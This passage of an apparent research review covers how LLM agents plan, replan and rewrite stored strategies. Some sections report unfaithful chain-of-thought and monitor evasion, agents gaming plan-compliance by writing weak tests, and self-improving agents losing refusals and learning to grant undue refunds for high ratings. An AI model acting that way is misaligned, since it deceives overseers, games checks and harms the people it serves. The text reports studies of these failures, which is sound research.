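Oota and colleagues then built a separate program for each planning mode. The program gives the agent the steps, so the agent can't reorder the plan. The table shows success rates for four arrangements. In the third, the model chooses the mode for each task. In the fourth, the researchers use one mode for every task, and the table shows the success rate of the best mode.

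| Tasks and model | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Enforced, model's choice of mode | Enforced, best single mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 79.6% (search) |
| ALFWorld, Gemma 4 26B | 11.2% | 15.3% | 56.0% | 60.0% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
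| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9% | 22.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, Gemma 4 26B | 12.7% | 12.6% | 25.7% | 29.0% (hierarchical) |

The paper's headline result, a rise in success rate from 0.48 to 0.92 on ALFWorld, compares an agent that tries each task once with a search that tries it about three times. If an agent succeeds 48% of the time, three independent attempts would include at least one success 86% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, since some tasks are harder than others and the judge can pick the wrong attempt, but much of the gain could still come from trying again. Retrying also works better in a simulation than in a real kitchen, where a robot can't undo its first attempt before starting the second.

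A fairer comparison is between the two arrangements in which the model chooses the mode. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 48.0% to 72.1% between them, although it may sometimes have chosen search. The hierarchical mode, which doesn't make rival attempts, reached 84.0%.

It is less clear whether keeping to the plan caused the improvement. The predefined mode tests this most directly, because the agent follows its original plan without revising it. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 55.6% in this mode and Qwen scored 55.0%, only 7.6 points and 1 point higher than with a plan in the prompt. Gemma, which did very badly with a plan in the prompt, gained 36 points. For the other two models, most of the improvement therefore seems to come from what the better modes add, such as dividing up the task or trying it several times.

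Enforcing the order of a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed every part of its hierarchical plan on only 37.1% of household tasks but succeeded on 84.0%. In nearly half of all tasks, it reached the goal without finishing the plan, so some of the parts it left undone must have been unnecessary.

### Choosing a mode and judging a plan

Choosing a planning mode is a decision about how to approach a task, so it belongs to a thinking plan. The models did this poorly. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have scored almost 20 points higher by always using search than by choosing a mode itself. Oota and colleagues say that the models' choices did worse than the best single mode in every case, but their table shows an exception on WebArena, where Gemma scored 43.2% with its own choices and 37.8% with the best single mode.

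Letting the models reason before choosing a mode didn't reliably help. On ALFWorld, it lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success from 72.1% to 65.6% but raised Gemma's from 56.0% to 59.7%. Adding examples of tasks paired with modes raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success from 65.6% to 81.2%, but examples made little difference on Mind2Web or SWE-bench.

Choosing modes better might not help much anyway. Oota and colleagues calculated the share of tasks that at least one mode solved, which is the score that perfect selection would achieve. On ALFWorld without search, this was 89.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but retrying the hierarchical mode three times solved 96.3%. On three of the benchmarks, retrying the best single mode came within three points of perfect selection or beat it. Most of the apparent benefit of matching the mode to the task therefore came from having several attempts.

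A plan's rated quality also did little to predict whether the agent would succeed. The researchers had a language model rate plans from 0 to 3 for how well they suited the task. The correlation between a plan's rating and success on that task was never stronger than 0.181, so the ratings explained at most about 3% of the variation in success. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's plans had an average rating of 2.84 and a 48% success rate when they went into the prompt, compared with 2.53 and 91% in search mode. Many of the averages were close to 3, so the ratings varied too little to predict much.

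### Good plans that agents can't execute

An agent may also try to follow a plan and fail. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave agents plans based on human expertise for 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. To make the plans, experts marked the essential steps, a language model put them into words, and the researchers corrected the result by hand.

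With these plans, GPT-5-nano completed every step on 38.5% of tasks and succeeded on 36.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 29.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%. These are small, cheap models, and GPT-5-nano also judged success, so the figures don't show what the best web agents can do.

The plans averaged only three steps, so GPT-5-nano would finish 38.5% of them if it completed each step about 73% of the time. It mostly struggled to turn steps into clicks and typing. About a third of its actions had no effect on the page, and 32% of its attempts to open a URL directly led to pages that didn't exist. Neither a better plan nor a program that enforced the order of the steps would fix these mistakes.

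### Instructions that agents always or never follow

Many software projects keep a file of standing instructions for coding agents, such as rules about naming, testing or documentation. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents followed such files in real projects. They used a language model to extract the instructions and write a small program to test each one, then ran these programs on changes made by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex.

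On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the changes it applied to. They followed 54.4% of the 2,053 instructions every time and never followed 37.3%. Part of this split comes from small samples, since half of the instructions applied to three or fewer changes. But among instructions that applied to at least five changes, agents still followed 86% either every time or never.

The measurements are rough. Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of the test programs and found that only 67 correctly tested their instruction. Some of the rest were too strict because they treated an example in the file as a requirement. Others reported that the agent had complied when there was no evidence either way.

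These instructions are mostly standing rules rather than steps in a plan, so the 59.8% isn't an estimate of plan compliance. But the study had to leave out instructions such as "run the linter" (a tool that checks code for common faults), because the finished code doesn't show whether the agent did it. An instruction such as "consider two explanations before changing anything" would be even harder to check. The study also can't show whether the file made a difference. An agent that always names its functions in a certain style will appear to follow a rule requiring that style, even if the rule had no effect.

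### Plans written for show

A plan doesn't guide an agent if the agent would have done the same things without it. Checking whether the agent followed the plan isn't enough to detect this, because its actions can match the plan perfectly even if it never used it. Researchers have to change or remove the plan and see whether the agent's actions change.

In some of their experiments, Liu and colleagues removed the plan or changed its order. Devstral-small had the highest compliance of the four models, but it followed mostly the same workflow without the plan. When told to patch the code before reproducing the bug, it still reproduced the bug first. Its average order score in successful runs was 0.75, the same score a run in the old order would get. The order of phases in the plan apparently had almost no effect on this model. DeepSeek-R1 complied less but depended on the plan more. Without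 it, the model often went straight from reading code to patching it, and it resolved far fewer issues.

A model that has memorized a fix from its training data could also carry out the steps of finding it without needing them. Liu and colleagues suspect that Devstral-small does this, partly because it could produce correct patches without validating them. Average compliance was 13% lower on their second set of issues, which the models are less likely to have seen. That comparison uses only 31 issues, which are also harder than those in the first set.

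Research on chains of thought has found a similar gap between what a model writes and what determines its answer. A chain of thought is called faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time. Cox and colleagues' test with rows of dots suggested that some written reasoning also has little effect on the answer.

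But models sometimes do rely on the reasoning they write. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that written reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard for the model to solve without it. This may apply less to an agent's plan. A model working through a long calculation needs its earlier lines to produce the next one, whereas an agent gets new information after every action and can often choose its next step from that alone.

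Nobody seems to have run the most direct test on plans that agents write themselves. Researchers could let an agent write a plan for the averaging bug, replace that plan with an equally sensible one that starts with the loading code, and see where the agent looks first. If it still opened the averaging function first, its own plan probably wasn't the reason.

### Approving a plan before it runs

Some coding tools ask the user to approve a plan before the agent acts. Claude Code, for example, has a mode in which the agent reads the code and proposes a plan, then waits for permission to edit files. Reviewing the plan is useful even if the agent later departs from it, because the user can see whether the agent has misunderstood the request. If the plan for the averaging bug is to replace missing entries with zeros, the user can reject it before the agent changes any code.

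An approved plan is weak evidence of what the agent will do next. The ReAct agents tested by Oota and colleagues followed at most 21% of their six- and seven-step household plans. Ratings of plan quality barely predicted success, so a convincing plan is little reassurance. An agent could also get a compliance score of 1 while following the steps in name only. For example, it could write a test, patch the code and run the test, but make the test so weak that it passes whatever the patch does.

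The user has more control if the harness turns parts of the plan into limits on what the agent can do. If the approved plan changes only the averaging function and its tests, the harness can block edits to other files. It can also refuse a patch until a new test has failed on the old code. If the agent finds a good reason to depart from the plan, such as a fault in the loading code, it has to stop and ask for new approval.

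These limits work for action plans because the harness can detect the actions, but they don't work for a plan to "consider whether the loading code is at fault", which the agent could satisfy by writing one sentence. The user could require evidence that the agent can get only by investigating, such as the contents of the column immediately after loading, printed by a command that the harness runs. That would show whether missing entries had become zeros, though the agent could still ignore the output when it writes the patch.

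## How firmly should an agent hold to its plan?

A plan saves reasoning only if the agent follows it for a while without reconsidering it. If the coding agent reopened its diagnosis of the averaging bug after every command, it would repeat the same reasoning each time. But if it printed the loaded column, saw zeros where the missing entries should be, and still went on patching the averaging function, following the plan would do harm.

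The philosopher Michael Bratman explained why people hold to plans in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). People have little time to think, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. Someone who has decided to drive to a meeting on Friday stops considering whether to go and thinks about the route instead. They also rule out options that conflict with the plan, such as lending out the car. A plan can narrow their thinking in this way only if they don't normally reconsider it. Bratman thought people rely mostly on habits about when to reopen a plan, and that following a good habit can be reasonable even on an occasion when reconsidering would have led to a better result.

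### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991) measured this trade-off in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid that *Introducing the Tileworld* had described a year earlier. Holes appear and disappear on the grid, and the agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes. They varied how fast the world changed, how long the agent took to plan, and how much of a plan it carried out before planning again. A bold agent finished its whole plan before making a new one, while a cautious agent planned again after every step.

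The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious one wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, the cautious agent tended to do better, since it could give up on a hole that had vanished or turn towards a new one nearby. Slow planning shifted the balance back towards the bold agent. Suppose a hole is eight steps away, each step takes one unit of time and each round of planning takes two. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 10 units. The cautious agent plans before every step and arrives after 24, by which time the hole may well have gone. If planning took no time, both would arrive after eight.

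A bold agent also did better if it dropped its plan when its target hole vanished than if it kept walking to the empty square.

Planning in Tileworld is simple route-finding, so the main drawback of replanning is the time it takes. With a language model, the new plan may also be worse than the old one.

### Planning always, never or sometimes

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, include this risk in their account of what planning costs. In their framework, an agent should make a new plan when the expected gain over continuing with the old one exceeds the cost in tokens, delay and instability. They write the cost of instability as

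$$C_{\text{noise}}=k\,f_p\,(1-\bar Q_p)$$

where $f_p$ is how often the agent plans, $\bar Q_p$ is the average quality of its plans and $k$ sets the scale. Frequent planning does no harm in this formula if every plan is perfect, and does the most harm when the plans are poor. The formula is conceptual, and they never calculate it for a real agent.

They tested how often an agent should plan in Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights off creatures. Llama 3.3 70B played without extra training. They then trained versions of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Some learned by reinforcement learning alone, while others first imitated 1,024 games played by the larger model. The versions that could choose when to plan wrote a new plan only when they judged the old one out of date.

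| Model and training | When it plans | Average reward | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Its own choice | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B, imitation then reinforcement learning | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
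| 8B, imitation then reinforcement learning | Its own choice | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Planning at every step took more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps and erased most of the benefit. In a second environment, where agents searched for a target in a partly hidden network, the agent that planned at every step backtracked most often, though agents that never planned also backtracked a lot.

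Paglieri and colleagues call the best intermediate planning rate a "Goldilocks" frequency and say the pattern is consistent across models and environments. But in their appendix, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the network search the more it planned, and the untrained 8B model declined sharply with more planning in Crafter. The gains are also small. The difference in reward between never planning and planning every four steps is 0.036, which is less than one of Crafter's 22 achievements.

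Asking an untrained model to plan only when necessary didn't work, because it usually planned either every time or not at all. Reinforcement learning made a large difference, but only after the model had been trained by imitation. With reinforcement learning alone, the model that could plan did worse than the one that couldn't. After both stages, the planning model beat the 70B model's best score with 85% fewer tokens.

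The fairer comparison is with the 8B model that had the same two stages of training without plans. Planning raised the reward from 0.298 to 0.387. But no 8B model had the same training with a fixed schedule, such as a plan every four steps, so this comparison can't show whether choosing *when* to plan caused the gain. Imitating games that include written plans may teach a model more about the game than imitating the moves alone. When the researchers penalised the trained agents for every token of planning, the agents planned less and scored about the same.

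Deciding when to write an action plan is a meta-level decision, and here a single model learned to make it without a separate controller.

### A full plan or a fresh decision at every step

An agent can also write out all its steps at the start and reconsider only when something fails. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) treat one such experiment as a challenge to the habit of reasoning afresh before every action. In that experiment, reported in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions by calling tools that look up information in databases or Wikipedia. One version of each agent chose one tool call at a time, while the other wrote a complete sequence of calls, ran it, and replanned the remaining calls only if one failed.

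Across five sets of questions, the step-by-step agent was more accurate in nine of 20 comparisons and less accurate in the other 11. Most differences were small, but three of the four cases below show larger gaps or especially large savings.

| Questions and model | Accuracy, full plan | Accuracy, step by step | Input tokens, full plan | Input tokens, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro, GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 21,144 | 97,239 |
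| GrailQA, Gemini-3-Flash | 84.5% | 69.1% | 14,493 | 51,923 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-5-mini | 60.5% | 59.3% | 29,062 | 51,442 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 61.5% | 23,911 | 33,917 |

Otani and colleagues conclude that full plans use a half to a third of the tokens that step-by-step planning does. The saving is in input tokens. A step-by-step agent used 1.3 to 4.7 times as many because it processes the tool descriptions again at every call. But full plans increased output for three of the four models, including Gemini-3-Flash, although the paper says they reduced it for that model. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, and a harness can often reuse the processing of repeated input, so full plans may save less money than the token counts suggest.

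Gemini-3-Flash's poor step-by-step results seem to come partly from loops. It repeated an identical call on 29.3% of GrailQA questions when working step by step, compared with 1.9% when it wrote full plans. Having to plan all the remaining steps after a failure may push a model to try something different. However, GPT-5-mini repeated calls on 39.5% of HotpotQA questions and lost hardly any accuracy, so repetition can waste calls without doing much other harm.

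The databases in this study didn't change while the agent worked, and the questions mostly determined which calls it needed. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that couldn't see all the information they needed. In one task, an agent had to reach a coin in a known room without knowing how the rooms connected. A conservative agent planned only as far as it had seen. An aggressive agent guessed the missing connections, planned all the way to the coin, and replanned when a move failed.

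Both kinds of agent solved similar numbers of problems, but the aggressive agents made far more failed moves. Without hints about the layout, the aggressive agents needed almost as many model calls as the conservative ones. With statistics such as "83% of the time, room 3 is to the west of room 8", they needed about 40% fewer. Part of that saving comes from better information, because the statistics were always accurate and the conservative agents never received them. Huang and colleagues also found that models wrote these probabilities into their plans almost as if they were facts. An agent that does this with an unreliable hint has no record that part of its plan was a guess.

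### Fixation on an early plan

An early plan can affect what an agent notices afterwards. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed expert chess players a position with a familiar winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. After finding the familiar sequence, the players said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had.

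Language models show a similar effect when information arrives in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues gave models the same tasks either in one message or with the details spread over several. Spreading out the details lowered scores by an average of 39%. Putting the same pieces in a single message removed most of the drop, so their wording wasn't the main cause. The models often guessed at missing details, wrote a full answer too early, and kept relying on it after later messages contradicted the guess. These were early answers rather than plans, and the models date from 2025 or before, but a coding agent that settles on a diagnosis before reading the loading code is in a similar position.

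*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measured how early agents settle on their next action. The researchers cut the reasoning off at many points and checked which action the model was most likely to choose at each one. Over 1,276 decisions, the preferred action stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. It had switched six times on average before that, so the models did consider alternatives. The timing alone doesn't show whether the second half of the reasoning checked a good choice or defended a bad one.

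*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) points out that an agent can reach the same wrong reading of a task on every run. Repeated runs therefore don't show whether the agent committed too early. The paper reserves the term "premature commitment" for cases where settling early prevents a useful revision. To measure that, researchers would have to give the agent evidence against its early plan and see whether it revises the plan.

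### Thinking instead of acting

The opposite failure is to keep planning when a quick action would answer the question. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this in about 4,000 runs by 19 models on real software issues. They describe three patterns. In analysis paralysis, the agent writes ever longer plans and does little. In rogue actions, it issues a chain of dependent commands without waiting to see whether the earlier ones worked. In premature disengagement, it stops because it has predicted the outcome instead of checking it. With the averaging bug, the agent might declare the patch correct without running the tests.

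A language model scored each run from 0 to 10 for these patterns without knowing whether the run had succeeded. Models with higher average scores resolved fewer issues. Among models trained to reason at length, each extra point was associated with a resolution rate about 8 percentage points lower. This is a correlation between models, and smaller models tended to score higher, so some of them may have overthought because they were failing.

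The overthinking score measures how far an agent relies on its own predictions when it could check them, so a lower score is better. The paper's text overstates two results. It reports that reasoning models scored nearly three times as high as other models, but the averages are 3.5 and 2.2. It also reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 35% higher at low reasoning effort than at high effort, but 2.77 is only about 14% more than 2.43. The direction of the second result matters more than its size, because o1 overthought less when it reasoned more, which shows that overthinking in this sense isn't the same as using a lot of tokens.

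The overthinking score was useful for choosing between attempts. o1 resolved 29.1% of issues for $1,400 at high effort and 21.0% for $400 at low effort. Making two low-effort attempts and keeping the one with the lower score raised the low-effort rate to 27.3% for $800, and making three attempts raised it to 30.3%.

A change to the interface had a much larger effect. When o1 could call tools through a built-in format instead of writing commands as text, it resolved 47.7% of issues, and its average overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. The interface may also explain why issuing several commands at once counts as a fault here, while Otani and colleagues' agents did it without losing accuracy. Their harness was built to take a full sequence, run it in order and report any failure. An agent that sends a sequence to a harness built for one command at a time may never learn which step failed.

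### What should reopen a plan?

An agent that neither replans at every step nor follows its plan blindly needs a trigger for reconsidering the plan. The main triggers would work differently on the averaging bug.

| Trigger | When the coding agent would reconsider | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | After every four commands | Wastes thought when nothing has changed and reacts late when something has |
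| Failed step | When a patch fails its test | Misses a wrong plan whose steps all succeed |
| Broken assumption | When the loaded column turns out to contain zeros | Works only if the agent recorded what the plan assumed |
| Learned choice | Whenever training has made the model likely to | Hard to inspect, and may not suit unfamiliar tasks |

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) compares several triggers for replanning in an agent that works alongside a partner. The paper's own agent keeps an estimate of what the partner is trying to do and replans when the partner's behaviour contradicts that estimate. The alternatives replanned every ten steps, whenever the partner finished something or picked up a relevant item, or whenever a separate language model advised it. They earned similar rewards but typically replanned tens of times per run, and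 sometimes more than a hundred, while the paper's agent replanned only a handful of times. Some alternatives did better in individual settings, but none did so consistently.

Testing an assumption takes more preparation than noticing a failed command. *DeepRewind* (2026) proposes that research agents record which claims, plans and passages of a draft depend on each early commitment. If new evidence overturns a commitment, the agent can undo only the work that depended on it. MOLGEN undid its guesses for a similar reason in 1981. *PreFlect* (2026) uses a looser trigger. Its agent replans when progress stalls or the plan no longer looks feasible, but it must first explain why the old plan stopped working.

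An agent doesn't have to replan at every trigger. In *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026), the triggers are failures, hazards and fixed intervals, and a controller decides whether to ignore them, allow a short round of planning, or allow more planning after repeated failures. This prevents one planning session from immediately setting off another.

The agent must also decide how much of the plan to replace. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, cites a benchmark of travel-planning agents in which starting again, repairing part of the plan and making small edits each worked best in some conditions. Tewari's model compares repair with a new plan. If $d$ is the share of the plan that the disruption affects, the advantage of repair is

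$$\varphi(d)=[c_P-c_R(d)]-\Delta(d)+\sigma n[\delta_P-\delta_R(d)]$$

Here $c_P$ and $c_R$ are the effort needed to make a new plan and to repair the old one, and $\Delta$ is how much worse the repaired plan is. The plan has $n$ steps, $\delta_P$ and $\delta_R$ measure how much replanning and repair change per step, and $\sigma$ is how much each change burdens people or agents who were relying on the old plan. Repair is better than replanning when $\varphi$ is positive. If neither is worth doing, the agent should give up the goal or ask for help.

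Suppose remaking a ten-step plan takes 4 units of effort and changes eight steps. If a fraction $d$ of the plan is affected, repairing it takes $3d$ units, leaves the plan worse by the equivalent of $5d$ units and changes $5d$ steps. If nobody else relies on the plan, repair is better until half the plan is affected. If each changed step makes 0.5 units of work for someone else, repair is better until about 76% is affected.

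How much an agent must recheck after a fault depends on how the plan's steps are linked. In a bug-fixing plan of four steps that each depend on the one before, a fault in a randomly chosen step means rechecking 2.5 steps on average. If the steps were independent, the agent would recheck only one. A wrong diagnosis at the start affects all four, so the agent should check the diagnosis before writing a patch.

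Tewari also shows that if making a new plan took no resources, the only reason to keep an old one would be that others depend on it. This result assumes that a successful new plan is the best one available. In Paglieri and colleagues' experiments, planning at every step did worse than planning every four steps, even before counting the extra tokens used. An agent with an unreliable planner therefore has another reason to keep its plan. A user's approval of the old plan is also a reason to keep it.

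## What goes wrong when a system rewrites its own strategy?

A bad plan usually affects only one task. If the coding agent patches the averaging function when the fault is in the loading code, it can drop the plan once the tests fail. But if it also writes "wrong averages come from the divisor" in its notes, it may look first in the wrong place on every later bug.

A self-modifying strategy changes in a loop. The agent acts, something judges the result, the system rewrites the stored strategy, and the agent acts again using the new version. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write one pass through the loop as

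$$\theta_{i+1}=f(\theta_i,\tau_i,r_i)$$

where $\theta_i$ is everything the system can change about itself before task $i$, $\tau_i$ is the record of what the agent did, $r_i$ is the feedback and $f$ is the method of rewriting. The feedback can come from the environment, such as a test result, or from the agent's own opinion of its work. If the feedback covers only whether the tests passed, nothing in the loop protects the agent's other good qualities.

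Systems differ in which part of themselves they rewrite.

| What changes | Example for the coding agent | How hard it is to inspect and undo |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and instructions | "Print the loaded column before changing a formula" | Easy: a person can read a line and delete it |
| Skills and tools | A script that compares a column before and after loading | Fairly easy, unless other work has come to depend on it |
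| Harness code | A rule to make three attempts and have a model pick one | Readable, but one change affects every task |
| Weights | Further training on the agent's own bug fixes | Hard: nobody can read the change, so undoing it means restoring an old copy |

Any of these can hold action plans or thinking plans. Most experiments measure only whether the whole stored strategy raises the success rate, so they provide little evidence about thinking plans in particular.

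### When a model rewrites all its notes

In Dynamic Cheatsheet, a model keeps notes of useful strategies and code, and can rewrite all of them after each task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Qizheng Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tracked the method on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent operates by writing code. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any notes.

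A model that has to rewrite a long document tends to summarise it, a failure called "context collapse". In one example, a single summary removed more than 99% of the text, but that is only one dramatic case. Dynamic Cheatsheet still helped in the main AppWorld comparison despite rewriting everything. It averaged 51.9% over four measures of success, against 42.4% for the same agent without notes.

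A strategy can also lose detail gradually. Zhang and colleagues cite research on prompts for writing software tests, in which repeated optimisation kept producing nearly the same general advice to check that the code works as expected. That advice is too general to help with any particular program.

The paper's own system, ACE, never has a model rewrite the whole file, which it calls a playbook. It uses the same model in three roles. A Generator attempts the task, a Reflector reads the record of the attempt and extracts lessons, and a Curator turns the lessons into short entries. An ordinary program then adds the entries to the playbook and removes near-duplicates. Each entry has an identifier and a count of how often the Generator marked it as helpful or harmful, so the system can correct one entry without changing the rest.

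The researchers tested ACE on AppWorld with and without these small edits. In AppWorld, a "scenario" is a group of related tasks, and it counts as complete only if the agent completes all of them.

| Version | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 63.7% | 42.9% |
| ACE without small edits | 67.3% | 46.4% |
| Complete ACE | 76.2% | 64.3% |

Averaging the two measures, ACE gained 17.0 points over the agent with no playbook, and 13.4 of those points depended on the small edits.

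Preserving lessons helps only if they are right. AppWorld runs the agent's code and reports errors, which gives the Reflector reliable feedback. FiNER, a test of labelling items in financial documents, provides no such signal. When ACE updated its notes after each FiNER question and had access to the correct answer, it raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7%. Without the answer, accuracy fell to 67.3%, slightly below the 68.3% that Dynamic Cheatsheet scored under the same conditions. But ACE still improved accuracy without the answers on a second financial test, and on FiNER with a different model.

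The researchers also had the Reflector write deliberately harmful lessons on FiNER. Accuracy was 78.3% with no harmful lessons, 76.1% when one in every five was harmful, and 66.7% when all of them were, which is below the score with no playbook. Occasional bad lessons therefore did little damage among many good ones. An agent that consistently misdiagnoses one kind of bug is closer to the worst case, because it would store the same wrong lesson each time.

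### Skills that models write for themselves

A skill is a folder of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts or reference material. The harness makes skills available, and the agent chooses which ones to open. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills that contributors prepared. These curated skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

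For three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills before starting each task.

| Agent | No skills | Its own skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three did worse with their own skills than with none. Li and colleagues read the records of the runs and found three reasons. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, sometimes it wrote skills instead of working on the task, and sometimes it used skills that were wrong but written with confidence.

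The benefit of curated skills is probably smaller on ordinary tasks, because the project's review favoured tasks where skills matter by rejecting those that showed no measurable difference between conditions. That filter doesn't explain why self-written skills did harm. However, the agents wrote those skills before attempting the task, so they had no results to learn from. The experiment therefore tests how well a model can write advice in advance, without the feedback that is supposed to make self-modification work.

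Other studies found that skills written without feedback had little or no effect, rather than a harmful one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites an earlier version of SkillsBench in which the average loss was only 1.3 points. *OpenSkill* (2026) gave the agent a five-step procedure for writing skills, but the agent succeeded on 30.7% of tasks, about the same as without skills. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) tested nine model configurations on 56 data-science tasks. Model-written skills gave no significant improvement, and a control text of the same length did about as well.

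An agent that adds a skill after every task will gradually build up a large, mixed collection. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that skills help less when agents have to find them in such a collection, because they struggle to tell which are worth opening. Li and colleagues say that finding skills usually isn't the obstacle, but in SkillsBench each task comes with the relevant skills in its own folder, so agents don't have to search a large collection.

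### Instruction files for coding agents

Many harnesses can generate a file that introduces an agent to a software project. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files with four combinations of model and harness. It used 300 established tasks and 138 new ones from less popular projects whose developers had written their own instruction files.

Files written by the models lowered success by 0.5 points on the established tasks and 2 points on the new ones, both well within chance. They also raised costs by 20% and 23%, respectively, because agents followed them and explored and tested more. The developers' own files raised success by 2.4 points, which could also be chance. They beat the model-written files by a margin that would arise by chance about 4% of the time, but this is weak evidence because it was one of four comparisons.

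*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result from 17 tasks and 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex. Context files made no measurable difference to correctness, though with so few tasks the study could rule out only effects larger than about 10 to 15 points. Most of the agents' failures were in designing and connecting the new code, which no description of the project would have fixed.

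ACE's playbooks may have helped where the generated instruction files didn't because their contents come from different sources. An ACE playbook records what happened when the agent tried something, while a generated instruction file mostly restates what the agent could find by reading the project. The studies used different tasks and models, though, and nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

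### Losing safeguards while improving

Shao and colleagues studied whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves, a problem they call "misevolution". In one experiment, an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing ordinary software issues and summarising its strategies. In another, a program called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving a workflow for a standard coding test, using Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers then gave both systems harmful coding requests.

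| What changed | Refused before | Refused after | Refused after a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored strategies | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The improved workflow uses extra effort in a common and seemingly harmless way. It makes three attempts at each task and has a model choose or combine the results. In that last step, the model favoured detailed, complete answers, and the most complete answer to a harmful request is often the most dangerous one.

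The drop in the other system is harder to interpret. Strategies for fixing bugs may have made the model more compliant, or any large amount of coding text in the prompt might have done the same. A control text of the same length, like the one in the data-science study, would have distinguished between these explanations.

Memory can also teach an agent to pursue the wrong goal. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which past experience rewarded a bad habit, such as a customer-service agent giving refunds to get high ratings. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the habit in more than 60% of cases, and no model did so without the stored experiences. The researchers wrote the cases to be tempting, so the figure doesn't show how often the problem would arise in practice. They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, in which the agent formed the habit by itself.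 It behaved safely until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and then its behaviour suddenly got much worse.

Reusing tools creates a different risk, because a tool that was adequate for one task may be unsafe for the next. In one example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records, where age and postal code can also identify a patient. Shao and colleagues tested eight models on 25 pairs of tasks designed to expose such problems, and on average 65.5% of the runs were unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also judged the runs, had the lowest unsafe rate, at 56.0%, though with only 25 cases its lead may mean little.

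Changes to the weights caused a slower decline. Models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves became steadily less safe over 200 training steps, even when the generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may hold up better. But the basic weakness would remain, because none of these loops rewarded the agent for refusing a harmful request.

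### Proving that a change helps

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would make only beneficial changes to itself. His Gödel machine works on its task while also searching for proofs about its own code. It can rewrite any part of that code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that

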